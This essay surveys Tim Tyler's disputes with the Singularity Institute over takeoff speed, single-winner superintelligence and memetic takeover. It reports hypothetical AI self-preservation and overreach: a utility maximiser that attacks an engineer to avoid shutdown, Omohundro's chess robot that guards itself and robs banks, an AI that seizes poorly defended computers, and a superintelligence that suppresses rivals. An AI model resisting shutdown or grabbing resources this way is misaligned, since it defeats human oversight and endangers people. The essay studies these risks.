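# Tim Tyler's criticism of the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

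## Tim Tyler and the case he disputed

Tim Tyler is a British writer on evolution and memetics, the study of culture as an evolving system of copied items called memes. From about 2007 to 2013 he commented heavily, as timtyler, on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, two websites whose contributors argued about rationality and the future of artificial intelligence. Much of his commentary criticized the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote at length on both sites, had co-founded it in 2000.

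The Institute warned that a superintelligence, an agent vastly smarter than a human in most domains, might arrive abruptly and leave nothing of value behind. Its answer was Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligent machine whose makers have given it goals that are reliably good for humanity. Tyler agreed with the Institute on a great deal. He too expected machines to supersede humans, and he described them with the same theory.

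### What Tyler wrote

Tyler's longest statements on the subject are essays and video transcripts on his website. The site's index, Lotus Artificial Life's *Essays*, lists about twenty under machine intelligence, with titles such as "The Wirehead Problem" and "Will machines take our jobs?", alongside groups on memetics, ageing and the application of Darwinism outside biology. Neither the index nor the essays most relevant here are dated, so they don't show the order in which Tyler reached his views or whether he changed them. The video transcripts also often omit the words Tyler is answering. In *Against The Singularity*, he responds to clips of Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson, but the transcript has only a bracketed note in place of each clip.

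Tyler published *Memetics* (2011), a 328-page book, through the self-publishing platform CreateSpace on 19 August of that year. In a launch video whose transcript he posted twelve days later, *My Memetics book on* (2011), he read out the book's central image, that humans are "apes with infected brains". The infection consists of ideas, some useful to their hosts and others harmful. He described memes as the first credible rival to DNA in three billion years. The book has thirty chapters and ends with the possibility of a memetic takeover, his term for culture held in machines displacing DNA as the main basis of heredity. Tyler saw machine intelligence as a late stage in the history of evolution, which makes his quarrels with the Institute easier to understand.

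Tyler continued his blog, On Memetics, after the book. *Aunger, Darwinizing Culture (review)*, from April 2012, reviews Robert Aunger's collection on the scientific status of memetics. In April 2013, Tyler (2013) was still reviewing the older literature and proposed the term "meme literacy". The timtyler profile on LessWrong has a sample of his comments, on topics from diet to the mathematics of induction. They carry no dates either, but some refer to MIRI by that name, so those date from 2013 or later. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) thanked Tyler for corrections and suggestions, in the same sentence as the Institute's Luke Muehlhauser.

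### Utility functions and Omohundro's drives

Tyler and the Institute both borrowed their picture of a future machine from economics. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes. An expected utility maximiser, as Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, defined it, considers its possible actions, computes their consequences, rates those consequences with its utility function, performs the action that promises the most and then repeats the process. Where consequences are uncertain, the machine weights each score by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

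EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*.

Tyler's example was a gold-mining machine. Suppose its utility function counts only tonnes of gold, and it is choosing between two sites with these invented figures. Site A has a 50% chance of yielding 10 tonnes and otherwise yields nothing, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Site B yields 4 tonnes for certain, so its expected utility is 4 and the machine picks A.

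Now an engineer comes to switch the machine off. Allowing this scores 0. Attacking the engineer succeeds nine times in ten, after which the machine can dig at A, so attacking scores 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The machine therefore attacks, even if it has no fear of death or grudge against the engineer, because its utility function doesn't count harm to people. If the designers had subtracted 10 for any attack on a person, attacking would have scored 4.5 − 10 = −5.5, and the machine would have let the engineer switch it off. In Tyler's account, the carelessly designed machine goes on to turn the whole planet to rubble in search of gold atoms.

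A real machine need not start out as an expected utility maximiser, but Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that self-improvement would push it towards becoming one. In a March 2008 talk, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better. A rival can exploit such circular preferences by offering trades that each look attractive but together leave the victim poorer. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities. Competition and natural selection penalise only the irrationalities that get exploited, but a machine that can inspect its own design has a reason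 to repair those that nobody has exploited yet.

Omohundro then asked what such a machine would do, and his paper *The basic AI drives* (2008) supplied the name for the answer. A drive, in his sense, is a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, sorted the drives into four groups and illustrated them with a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning games against good players:

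- The robot protects itself, because an unplugged robot wins no games. It guards its utility function most closely of all: a robot that also cared about checkers would play less chess.
- It acquires resources. Money buys chess books and tutors, more computers allow deeper search, and the utility function has no objection to robbing banks.
- It uses what it has more efficiently, since an improvement to its search algorithm costs something once and pays off for the rest of its life.
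- It redesigns itself, which requires an accurate model of its own workings and an explicit statement of its goals.

Omohundro compared the result to "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". He allowed exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment to change its goals. Carl Shulman, who also argued with Tyler online, had suggested to Omohundro that an agent might gain by giving itself a taste for retribution, if that deterred enemies who could see it. Omohundro proposed building machines with cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement, much as human societies restrain sociopaths.

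In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) objected to the word "drive" because it suggests the kind of inner urge people feel. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The argument requires only that an AI have reasons to act.

### The Institute's case in six steps

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), from the end of the period, is the tidiest summary of the case. The account that follows adds detail from related writings.

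1. Machines can improve themselves. Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, quoted the origin of the idea. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The Institute's work was largely about that proviso.

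2. Improvement may be fast. MIRI expected a sufficiently smart AI to find large gains that it could make quickly and then reinvest, for instance by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing server time. It would reach a very high level of intelligence before such gains ran out. In passages that Tyler reproduced, Yudkowsky wrote of a possible "huge jump in intelligence" past some critical threshold, and Bostrom suggested that the passage from roughly human level to full superintelligence might take "days rather than years". This passage is what people in the debate call takeoff.

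3. Almost any goal can go with high intelligence. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a mind can apply that skill to counting the grains of sand on a beach as well as to anything nobler. He noted some limits: a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis does not depend on moral scepticism. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty grasps them. Nor does the thesis imply that programmers would find it easy to install the goal they want.

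4. Most goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown. This is Omohundro's argument, which Bostrom restated as the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Malice has no role in it. In the phrase MIRI used, the AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else". By step 3, though, an AI that did love people is also possible, and it would not want to break them up for parts.

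5. Human values are complex and hard to specify. MIRI put this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. Even an idealised version of human preferences would take a long program to write down, and a goal chosen at random would almost certainly miss it. A near miss might be no better. Yudkowsky, in *Value is Fragile*, imagined a mind with almost every human value except the dislike of repetition, which replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another of his imagined minds enjoys the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend and does neither. He had no objection to a future full of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits; he thought that such a future, too, would come about only if its builders inherited the human values that make it attractive.

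6. So the first superintelligence must be Friendly. MIRI did not propose that programmers write out a list of good-sounding aims. They should build a machine that works out what people would want if they knew more and understood their own decisions better, an approach for which Bostrom had coined the name "indirect normativity". The machine's goals would then have to survive "a billion sequential self-modifications". A sloppier project could skip that work and still set off an intelligence explosion, so MIRI wanted a Friendly AI project with enough of an advantage to finish first.

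The Institute also supported the fifth step with a thought experiment. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagined a "Golem Genie" with unlimited power and no common sense, which will enforce whatever moral theory it is given throughout the universe. If asked to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds, each in an endless loop of bliss. If asked to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If asked to satisfy human desires, it may find that the easiest method is to rewire people so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm called these examples intuition pumps, and they are persuasive only if the machine really is that powerful and that literal.

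The steps also depend on one another. If improvement were slow, people might have time to notice a bad goal and correct it, so the need to get the goal right at the first attempt is urgent largely because of step 2. The number of machines also matters. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote about a single AI for simplicity. They acknowledged in a note that several might undergo intelligence explosions at about the same time and compete for years or decades, but they didn't discuss that case for lack of space.

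MIRI was more concerned that nobody knew how to make a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences than it was about villains. It said some of the problems were so basic that it could not have described a solution even with infinite computing power to run it on.

### Common ground and points of dispute

Tyler accepted more of this than the tone of his essays suggests. In *Against The Singularity*, he dismissed the term "the singularity" as bad marketing and urged enthusiasts to drop it, but he called the intelligence explosion a reasonable concept that already had a perfectly good name. He expected an "intelligence revolution" to rank alongside the agricultural and industrial ones. In a talk on takeoff, he saw "considerable scope for social, economic and political disruption" in machines that improve their own design.

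Tyler also granted most of the theory about goals. In *Handicapped Superintelligence*, he thought that people could build intelligent machines with almost any utility function, and that there were reasons to expect such goals to stay fairly stable. This is close to the Institute's third step. His gold-mining machine, which resists anyone who tries to switch it off, is an example of the fourth. Like the Institute, he compared a powerful superintelligent agent to a genie that grants wishes, and in *Stopping Superintelligence* he thought that building a machine with human values at the first attempt would be a hard engineering problem.

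Tyler and the Institute parted on three points:

- Tyler held that the intelligence explosion was already under way, in the combined system of people and machines, and would not begin suddenly at some future date.
- He thought that wiring a dependence on humans into a superintelligence could handicap civilisation in the long run, whereas Yudkowsky expected a future cut off from human values to be worth almost nothing.
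- He denied that humans needed Friendly AI in order to flourish, and he expected less exacting projects to finish before one that insisted on it.

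## Whether machine intelligence will take off suddenly and whether one system will win

### The objection to the word "singularity"

Tyler traced the futurists' use of "singularity" to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described a point at which old models of the world stop working. In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, Tyler objected that the word suggests growth that becomes infinite at some date. He thought technology was growing exponentially, and an exponential curve has no such point and looks the same everywhere apart from its scale.

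Two growth laws show the difference. Let *y* be the level of technology, starting at 1. Under exponential growth, the rate of increase is proportional to the level:

d*y*/d*t* = 0.1 × *y*, which gives *y* = e^(0.1*t*).

If the rate is proportional to the square of the level instead, then

d*y*/d*t* = 0.1 × *y*², which gives *y* = 1 / (1 − 0.1*t*).

| Time | Rate proportional to the level | Rate proportional to its square |
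|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite |

The exponential quantity doubles every 6.9 units of time, whether it is going from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Under the square law, the first doubling takes 5 units, the next 2.5 and the one after that 1.25, so infinitely many doublings occur before time 10.

Tyler knew that hardly any futurists expected literal infinity. Most said that by "singularity" they meant a horizon past which nobody can predict. He answered that predictions fail because small uncertainties grow, at different speeds for different things. Some events are unpredictable a few seconds ahead and others are predictable over billions of years, so there is no single date at which prediction stops. He preferred Good's term, "intelligence explosion", because real explosions also begin with exponential growth and later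 peter out.

This is a fair complaint about the word, but an abrupt takeoff only requires growth to become much faster, not infinite, once machines do the research. Tyler's main reply was that machines had been doing part of the research for decades.

### An explosion already under way

Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that outdoes every human at everything. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler thought the explosion had already begun, because it requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, and people and their machines together already form one. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Programs already translate high-level languages into machine code, detect errors, run tests and refactor code (tidy it without changing what it does). Tyler expected machines to take over the human part of this work gradually.

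He also denied that there was a human level for machines to cross, because people's abilities vary widely and machines have different strengths from people. Machines were already far better at chess and at factoring large numbers, but far worse at much else. He argued that a machine of "roughly human-level" intelligence would be vastly superior in some domains and vastly inferior in others, and that machines would overtake people one domain at a time.

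Those who expect a takeoff also need to decide what counts as its start. In *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, Tyler expected the "seed" to be an existing company of people and machines rather than a program alone in a laboratory. If the seed was Google, which he dated to 1996, then self-improvement had already been going on for 15 years with little sign of advanced machine intelligence.

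The comparison with companies has a weakness that Tyler came close to conceding. In *How long before superintelligence?*, he explained that a company is not a superintelligence because its members communicate through narrow channels, so it can only do well on problems that it can split up. At the board game Go, a company may play little better than its best employee. A single machine without those bottlenecks might improve itself in ways that no company can, so Google's slow progress is limited evidence about how fast such a machine would improve.

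Tyler also expected no sudden speed-up when people stopped taking part in development. By then automated "code wizards" would be writing most of the code, so progress would already be fast. People would insist on reviewing the machines' work, but less often as their confidence grew.

This argument still allows for a large speedup. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of improvement takes 100 days, 10 of which are human work. If machines did the other 90 days' work instantly, a round would still take 10 days. Cutting the human work to one day would then make the process ten times faster, and cutting it to a tenth of a day would make it ten times faster again. The pace would have risen a hundredfold while people withdrew in small steps. Whether that felt sudden would depend on how soon people came to trust the machines.

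Tyler did not mean that the change would be slow. He expected "extremely rapid progress" and found the prospect alarming. This is why he only partly agreed with J. Storrs Hall, the author of *Beyond AI* and another sceptic about rapid takeoff. Tyler liked Hall's conclusions and rejected many of the arguments for them:

- Hall thought that a machine would have to earn its living and could spare only a small share of its resources for self-improvement. Tyler replied that a small share of a very large revenue is still an enormous research budget.
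- Hall expected the machine to buy its chips from Intel, since Intel would always be better at making them. Tyler agreed that it would start that way. But if regulators blocked a technology-sharing deal, the machine might lose patience, develop its own chips and overtake Intel.
- Hall said that an artificial computer scientist would add just one more scientist to the field. Tyler pointed out that its owners could copy it.

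The last reply is a problem for Tyler's own position. No company has ever been able to copy its best researcher a thousand times overnight, so past trends may not continue if that becomes possible.

### How many insights remained

Tyler's gradualism also rested on a guess about how many discoveries machine intelligence still needed. If it needed one big discovery, it could arrive at almost any time and change things quickly, whereas a need for many small ones would make progress steadier and easier to forecast. *The number of insights before superintelligence* compared the problem with powered flight, where a few basic principles led to a long engineering project. Tyler suspected that the main principles of machine intelligence were already known: it is an adaptive learning process, and large numbers of simple components can carry it out.

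Tyler thought the best case for a "magic bullet" was that the brain consists largely of simple cells, so whoever understood the cells could build something like grey matter. Even then, the builders would need to work out attention, the several stages of memory and which emotions to include. He also thought the slow, painful progress of speech recognition counted against a sudden breakthrough.

Tyler concluded that each generation of machines would have to compete with the products of the previous one, so none would start with a massive advantage. He also thought a large, well-funded organisation would probably build machine intelligence first, and that people working on the problem in basements and garages should look into getting hired.

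### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

Yudkowsky argued the opposite in a long exchange with Hanson on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and MIRI collected the material in a 2013 book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was the participants' word for a fast, local jump in one AI's ability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, quotes a passage saying that by "fast" Yudkowsky meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

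Yudkowsky's central argument, in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), was about feedback. Evolution improved brains without becoming much better at improving them, and scientists increased human knowledge with brains whose basic design stayed the same. An AI that rewrites its own thinking, by contrast, improves its ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky thought that once this process began to feed on itself, it should either stall quickly or accelerate explosively. Smooth progress at human speed would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he remarked that it would be "really odd" for Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, to stay exponential once the computers were doing the research.

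The mathematics alone doesn't make the keyhole narrow. One commenter observed that simple exponential growth can occur at any rate, fast or slow. Some other growth laws also give neither a flat line nor an explosion. If growth is proportional to the square root of the level, with the same starting point and constant as before, the level reaches 2.25 at time 10 and 36 at time 100. Yudkowsky gave a better version of the argument in the comments, saying that human timescales are a narrow range and there is no particular reason for a machine's progress to fall within it. Another commenter replied that the AI would start out tied to human timescales, because people would do the early work on it and build its parts.

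Yudkowsky added several ways in which a slow machine might suddenly become fast:

- **More hardware.** Imagine an AI on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to make the improvements it has in mind. It takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. If 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times faster, fifty years still becomes five, and every later improvement runs on the larger machine.
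- **Unused speed.** Neurons fire perhaps 100 times a second, while a processor of the time ran through two billion cycles. Nobody knew how to use that speed for thinking, so whoever found out might gain a great deal at once.
- **Insight.** Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook on it.

He also cited human evolution, in which brains grew about fivefold in five million years, and said that a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

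Tyler answered most of this in his takeoff talk. He argued that spammers and volunteer computing projects were already exploiting idle computers, and researchers were already re-analysing one another's data, so a superintelligence would have less left to exploit than Yudkowsky supposed. Tyler couldn't rule out one big insight, but he saw little or no sign of it. He dismissed the idea that a scanned human brain, run on a computer, would suddenly deliver useful machine intelligence as "too ridiculous to discuss further".

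### Tyler's exchanges under the debate

In the comments, Tyler objected to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that the feedback loop was ancient because brains had helped to choose the next generation of brains through sexual selection. Yudkowsky cited this as an example of silliness. A cavewoman doesn't choose a mate because she foresees that his slightly mutated visual cortex will make further useful mutations possible. Her preferences change which traits spread, but evolution still can't plan ahead. Yudkowsky had the better argument there, but his reply doesn't work against Tyler's stronger example, since engineers who use computers to design computers do plan ahead.

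Another exchange concerned refactoring. Yudkowsky suggested that Tyler had read his analysis of a self-optimising compiler, forgotten it and reinvented it as an objection. Tyler answered that his essay dated from 3 February and Yudkowsky's from 25 November. He had worked on refactoring tools and had seen their abilities grow in a vast number of tiny steps, with no sudden gains. Someone else then raised the objection Tyler most needed to answer, that machines were not writing the code for those steps. If machines began writing it faster than people did, past progress might be a poor guide to the future.

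At other times Tyler took Yudkowsky's side. The commenter Tyrrell_McAllister2 could not see why Yudkowsky was discussing the origin of life in an argument about AI. Tyler replied that anyone considering a possible world takeover should obviously look at earlier genetic takeovers. When the commenter said the analogy broke down on closer inspection, Tyler asked what outcome other than a memetic takeover was plausible.

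### The first superintelligence and its rivals

In *The Second Superintelligence*, Tyler predicted that the first superintelligence would expand rapidly, become ubiquitous and outcompete its rivals, although a reader of his takeoff essays might expect him to predict many competing machines. He thought that if a company built it, the government would acquire it, or it would grow powerful enough to control the government. The first superintelligence would also have a reason to stop others from appearing, since an agent with different goals is a potential threat to its own.

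Tyler thought antitrust law was much of the reason companies hadn't already merged into one, but he doubted that regulators could restrain an opponent so much smarter than they were. He argued that information technology already favoured a single winner because customers get locked in. Secrecy would also help the leader, since an intelligent program can stay on its owner's servers, where rivals can't easily copy it, while a patent would only disclose the invention. He thought it unlikely that two superintelligences would exist at once, and the possibility worried him. They would probably fight, and a one-sided fight might cause fewer casualties than an even one.

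Tyler expected one organisation, perhaps Google or the US National Security Agency, to pull ahead before it built a superintelligence. This part of his view fits his gradualism, because the organisation's advantage would come from years of accumulated secrets and would not require a sudden jump.

Other parts of Tyler's position don't fit together. If machines overtake people one domain at a time, with no particular moment of crossing, it is hard to say which machine is the "first" superintelligence. If each generation competes with the last and none has a massive advantage, it is hard to see how one could displace the others. The size of a lead depends on the speed of progress. Suppose two companies follow the same path a year apart. If ability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is about 4,000 (2¹²) times as capable.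 The single winner Tyler predicted would therefore require either very rapid growth, which he did expect, or a rival that falls further behind.

His attitude to a single winner seems to have changed. In the talk he described competition as a stupid way to organise things and looked forward to "a world of peaceful cooperation". His blog post *Technological determinism* (2014) discusses one agent taking over evolution and steering it by its own whims. He called such agents "messed-up" and "short-sighted", and agreed with most people that global monopolies are undesirable. He was also less sure that one would arise. He compared a monopoly to a field planted with a single crop, which parasites soon attack, but he couldn't rule one out. The talk is undated, but it treats 2016 as up to a decade away, so it probably came before the post.

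### How the forecasts about pace turned out

Tyler predicted well how machines would enter research. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research, while people still worked alongside it. Machines had passed people in one domain after another, and their abilities remained uneven. The work did come from large organisations. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* dates the modern era of AI to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet succeeded largely because its makers could make it much bigger by running it on graphics chips. Most later progress also depended on more computing power. Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter far more, and thought a desktop computer from 1996 might be enough to run a human-level mind.

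The review gives Hanson a modest overall win in the debate, but it credits Yudkowsky with the better forecast of whether AI would arrive before brain emulations. Tyler, who scorned emulation, was also right about that. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that AI had scaled and generalised earlier and faster than in the view he defended against Hanson. He took this as a warning that events could be even more extreme than he had argued.

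None of this settles what happens when machines can do all the research. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expected AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Its main evidence was that AI already seemed to be speeding up one laboratory's research. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at only about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

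The faster forecast combines Tyler's mechanism with a speed closer to Yudkowsky's. A takeoff that begins with years of partial automation differs from the jump Yudkowsky described in 2008, but its last stage could still be too quick for people to correct a mistake.

Tyler's probability curve for the arrival of superintelligence peaked around 2025, with a wide spread. Superintelligence, which he defined as an agent vastly smarter than a human in most domains, had not arrived by December 2026. Missing by a year or two would be a very good result for a forecast made more than a decade earlier. If superintelligence arrived on Erdil's date, the forecast would be mediocre. Yudkowsky had declined to predict even the decade.

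Go was a worse guide to machine intelligence. Tyler called it probably the best single measure with a long record, at a time when the best programs were ranked 1 or 2 kyu, just below the expert grades. He thought Go might take machines to "within spitting distance" of broad human ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, but it could only play Go. Tyler had warned that a specialised program might defeat any single test, and recommended using several.

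The experts he cited were no more accurate. He reproduced a 1997 survey in which 28 Go programmers predicted the year a program would become world champion. Four said 2010 or earlier, none chose a year from 2011 to 2022, and half said 2097 or later.

### How the forecasts about concentration turned out

Tyler expected the first trillionaire "probably before 2016". In 2016, *Forbes* put the fortune of the richest person, Bill Gates, at $75 billion, less than a tenth of that. Tyler's reasoning is also odd. He dated the first millionaire to 1716 and the first billionaire to 1916. If fortunes grew a thousandfold every two centuries, the first trillionaire would appear in 2116. A date of 2016 requires the next thousandfold increase to take half as long as the last. If each later increase also took half as long as the one before, fortunes would become infinite in 2116. Tyler ridiculed this kind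 of curve in *The Singularity is Nonsense*.

Tyler's forecast of a single winner has fared badly so far. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models among the most capable, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only months behind. Leading companies have kept their best systems on their own servers, as Tyler predicted, but this has not held off rivals as he expected it to.

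One reason is that the field settled on a shared design, a kind of neural network called the transformer, so an improvement to it is useful to nearly everyone. Hanson had expected designs to converge, whereas Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AIs would differ so much internally that an improvement to one would seldom help another. Rivals can also learn from a model without seeing inside it by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. In November 2026, Reuters quoted an unnamed US official in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

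Tyler's prediction was about superintelligence, so a close race before it arrives doesn't refute him. The leading laboratories also had stronger models that they hadn't released, which makes their real lead hard to measure. But he had expected one organisation to take a clear lead before anyone built superintelligence, and by the end of 2026 none visibly had.

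## Cultural evolution, machine successors and what they should value

### From genetic takeover to memetic takeover

Whichever organisation came out ahead, Tyler expected a memetic takeover to follow. He adapted the idea from a theory about the origin of life.

The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first organisms were clay crystals and that today's genetic material came later. In *Genetic Takeover*, an essay on his website The Origin of Life, Tyler explained how such a switch could happen gradually, with every organism still inheriting working instructions from its parents. An organism makes a second substance as part of its metabolism, and its offspring inherit some of it. They don't yet depend on this substance, so errors in it are rarely fatal and natural selection can improve it. Eventually it does the old genes' work better than they do, and the old genes disappear without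 their instructions ever being translated into the new material.

Tyler compared the old material to a booster rocket. DNA was too sophisticated to form unaided on the early Earth, so a cruder system had to get life off the ground. He thought this was very likely even if Cairns-Smith was wrong about clay, and he expected culture to displace DNA in the same way:

1. People inherit culture as well as genes. Birds inherit songs too, but the songs change so much that within a few generations they no longer identify the family. Writing and digital storage preserve far more, and far more accurately.
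2. Some ideas and techniques spread better than others, so culture evolves. For most of its history it needed human brains to store and copy it.
3. Computers can now do both jobs. DNA is slow to read, hard to rewrite and usable only where there is liquid water, and finding one passage means winding through it like a tape.
4. Once networked machines can copy culture and build more machines without help, culture no longer needs people. DNA may survive for a long time, but it loses its central place.

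Tyler credited the robot builder Hans Moravec with first suggesting a modern takeover of this kind.

Tyler expected it to remove most existing organisms. In a synopsis of his essay *The Engineered Future*, he dismissed the world of *Star Trek*, full of unmodified humans, as a fantasy that suits human actors. Engineers can use everything natural selection uses, including random mutation, and can also plan ahead, borrow parts from any species and test designs in simulation. He pointed out that skyscrapers already stood taller than trees and jets dived faster than peregrine falcons. But each of these examples compares only one quality. Unlike skyscrapers, trees also grow from seeds, repair themselves and reproduce.

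*Measuring the Machine Takeover* (Tyler, 2009) suggested tracking the takeover by comparing the weight of machines with that of living things. Tyler would leave out structural material, since it is hard to say whether a slab of concrete counts, and compare sensors, processors and moving parts with their biological equivalents. He had no figures, but thought nature was clearly still ahead in every category. Weight is a poor guide to control, though, since the brain directs the body but makes up only about 2% of its mass, a figure Tyler used in a later argument.

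The psychologist Susan Blackmore gave a similar account but added a third replicator, meaning a third kind of information that gets copied. In *Temes*, she counted genes as the first, memes as the second, and digital information that machines copy, vary and select as the third. Her example of the third was a search engine, which assembles a new set of pages for each request. She called this replicator a "teme", short for technological meme, and spelled it "treme" in *Tremes*. *Susan Blackmore's "temes"* (2010), a video transcript by Tyler, treats the word itself as a small case of cultural evolution, since "teme" descends from "meme", which descends from "gene". Tyler's own account doesn't require a third replicator, because a meme that moves from a brain to a computer is still a meme.

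### Whether genes hold culture on a leash

In 1981 Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson wrote that natural selection keeps culture "on a leash". *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* (2014) defended that conclusion using the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / w̄.

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection, and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures changes that occur during copying. The copies are children in the case of genes, and can be pupils in the case of culture.

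An idea can therefore spread even if its believers leave fewer descendants. For example, it might persuade people to have one child instead of two, while each believer converts three other people. The 2014 paper allowed for this, but argued that genes for more discriminating learners would then spread too, since people who resist the idea have more children, so culture could never become completely independent of genes.

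Tyler called the argument a joke. Selection against an outcome doesn't always prevent it, he argued, since the dodo died out even though there was surely selection against its extinction. Parasites also sometimes exterminate their hosts. His example was avian malaria and birdpox, which he blamed for the loss of a substantial share of Hawaii's birds in the late nineteenth century. A parasite is most dangerous when it has several host species, because it can survive the extinction of any one of them. Memes that can reproduce through networked machines would likewise be able to survive the extinction of humans.

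Natural selection also tightens the leash slowly. A gene that gives its carriers a 1% reproductive advantage takes about 460 generations to spread from 1% to half of a population. At 25 years a generation, that is more than 11,000 years, and computers have existed for less than a century. So Tyler was right that the leash could break. His parasite examples don't show that it will, however, because machines still need people to build chips and run power stations, while the malaria that infected Hawaiian birds didn't need the birds to make the mosquitoes that spread it.

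In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky used the Price equation to argue that competition alone doesn't produce evolution. Companies compete, fail and occasionally spin off new companies, but their distant descendants don't resemble them closely enough for selection to accumulate improvements. Self-copying machines might not evolve either, because their designers could encrypt the instructions so that any copying error turned them into gibberish, leaving no working variants to select.

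The point about companies barely weakens Tyler's forecast, since computers copy files almost perfectly and engineers introduce variation deliberately. The point about encryption is more serious because machines could replace DNA and then stop evolving, or evolve only as their owner chose. Tyler accepted in *Handicapped Superintelligence* that a sufficiently powerful agent could direct evolution in this way.

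### What a fast takeover would lose

Tyler did not want the takeover to happen as quickly as possible. He expected it to be disruptive, perhaps with a mass extinction, and thought much useful inherited information could be lost by accident. He thought nature reserves and historical simulations might save many species, but he was less sure about people, because a reserve for ten billion humans would be expensive.

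Tyler's *Takeover types* describes four possible futures. War, a meteorite or an alien invasion might destroy humanity and its technology. Humans might re-engineer their own genes fast enough to keep up with machines. They might form a close symbiosis with machines that eventually replaced their genetic material. Or the symbiosis might be more distant, with something like robot-making companies evolving into the dominant form of life. Tyler thought the two kinds of symbiosis most probable and wanted the close one. If the old and new systems work together for a long time, information can pass between them even without a mechanism to translate one into the other. A computer virus that grew into a new form of life would preserve much less of its makers.

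Tyler was also a technological determinist who thought technology largely drives history, though chance plays some part. He therefore doubted that anyone could do much to slow the machines. He advised speeding up the improvement of humans and their companion species, which might prolong their usefulness but would not keep them level with machines. This advice seems hard to follow on his own assumptions, because in his 2009 talk he expected genetic engineering of humans to come too late to matter much and thought a merger of people and machines unlikely.

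### Swarms of simple machines

By late 2014, Tyler thought that machines might reproduce humanity's cultural explosion without matching human intelligence. He argued that the explosion began because our ancestors became good at learning from one another, and that large brains were more a result than a cause, having evolved to house memes. Since machines can copy one another easily and engineers can make them social, he proposed working on swarms of "stupid minions" instead of trying to build human-level intelligence directly.

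Experiments with groups of language models support part of this. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, randomly paired agents within groups of 24 to 200 and had each agent choose a name from a shared list. Agents gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could remember only its own recent rounds, and the instructions did not mention a wider group. The groups still settled on shared names, and some developed a collective preference for particular names when the individual agents had none.

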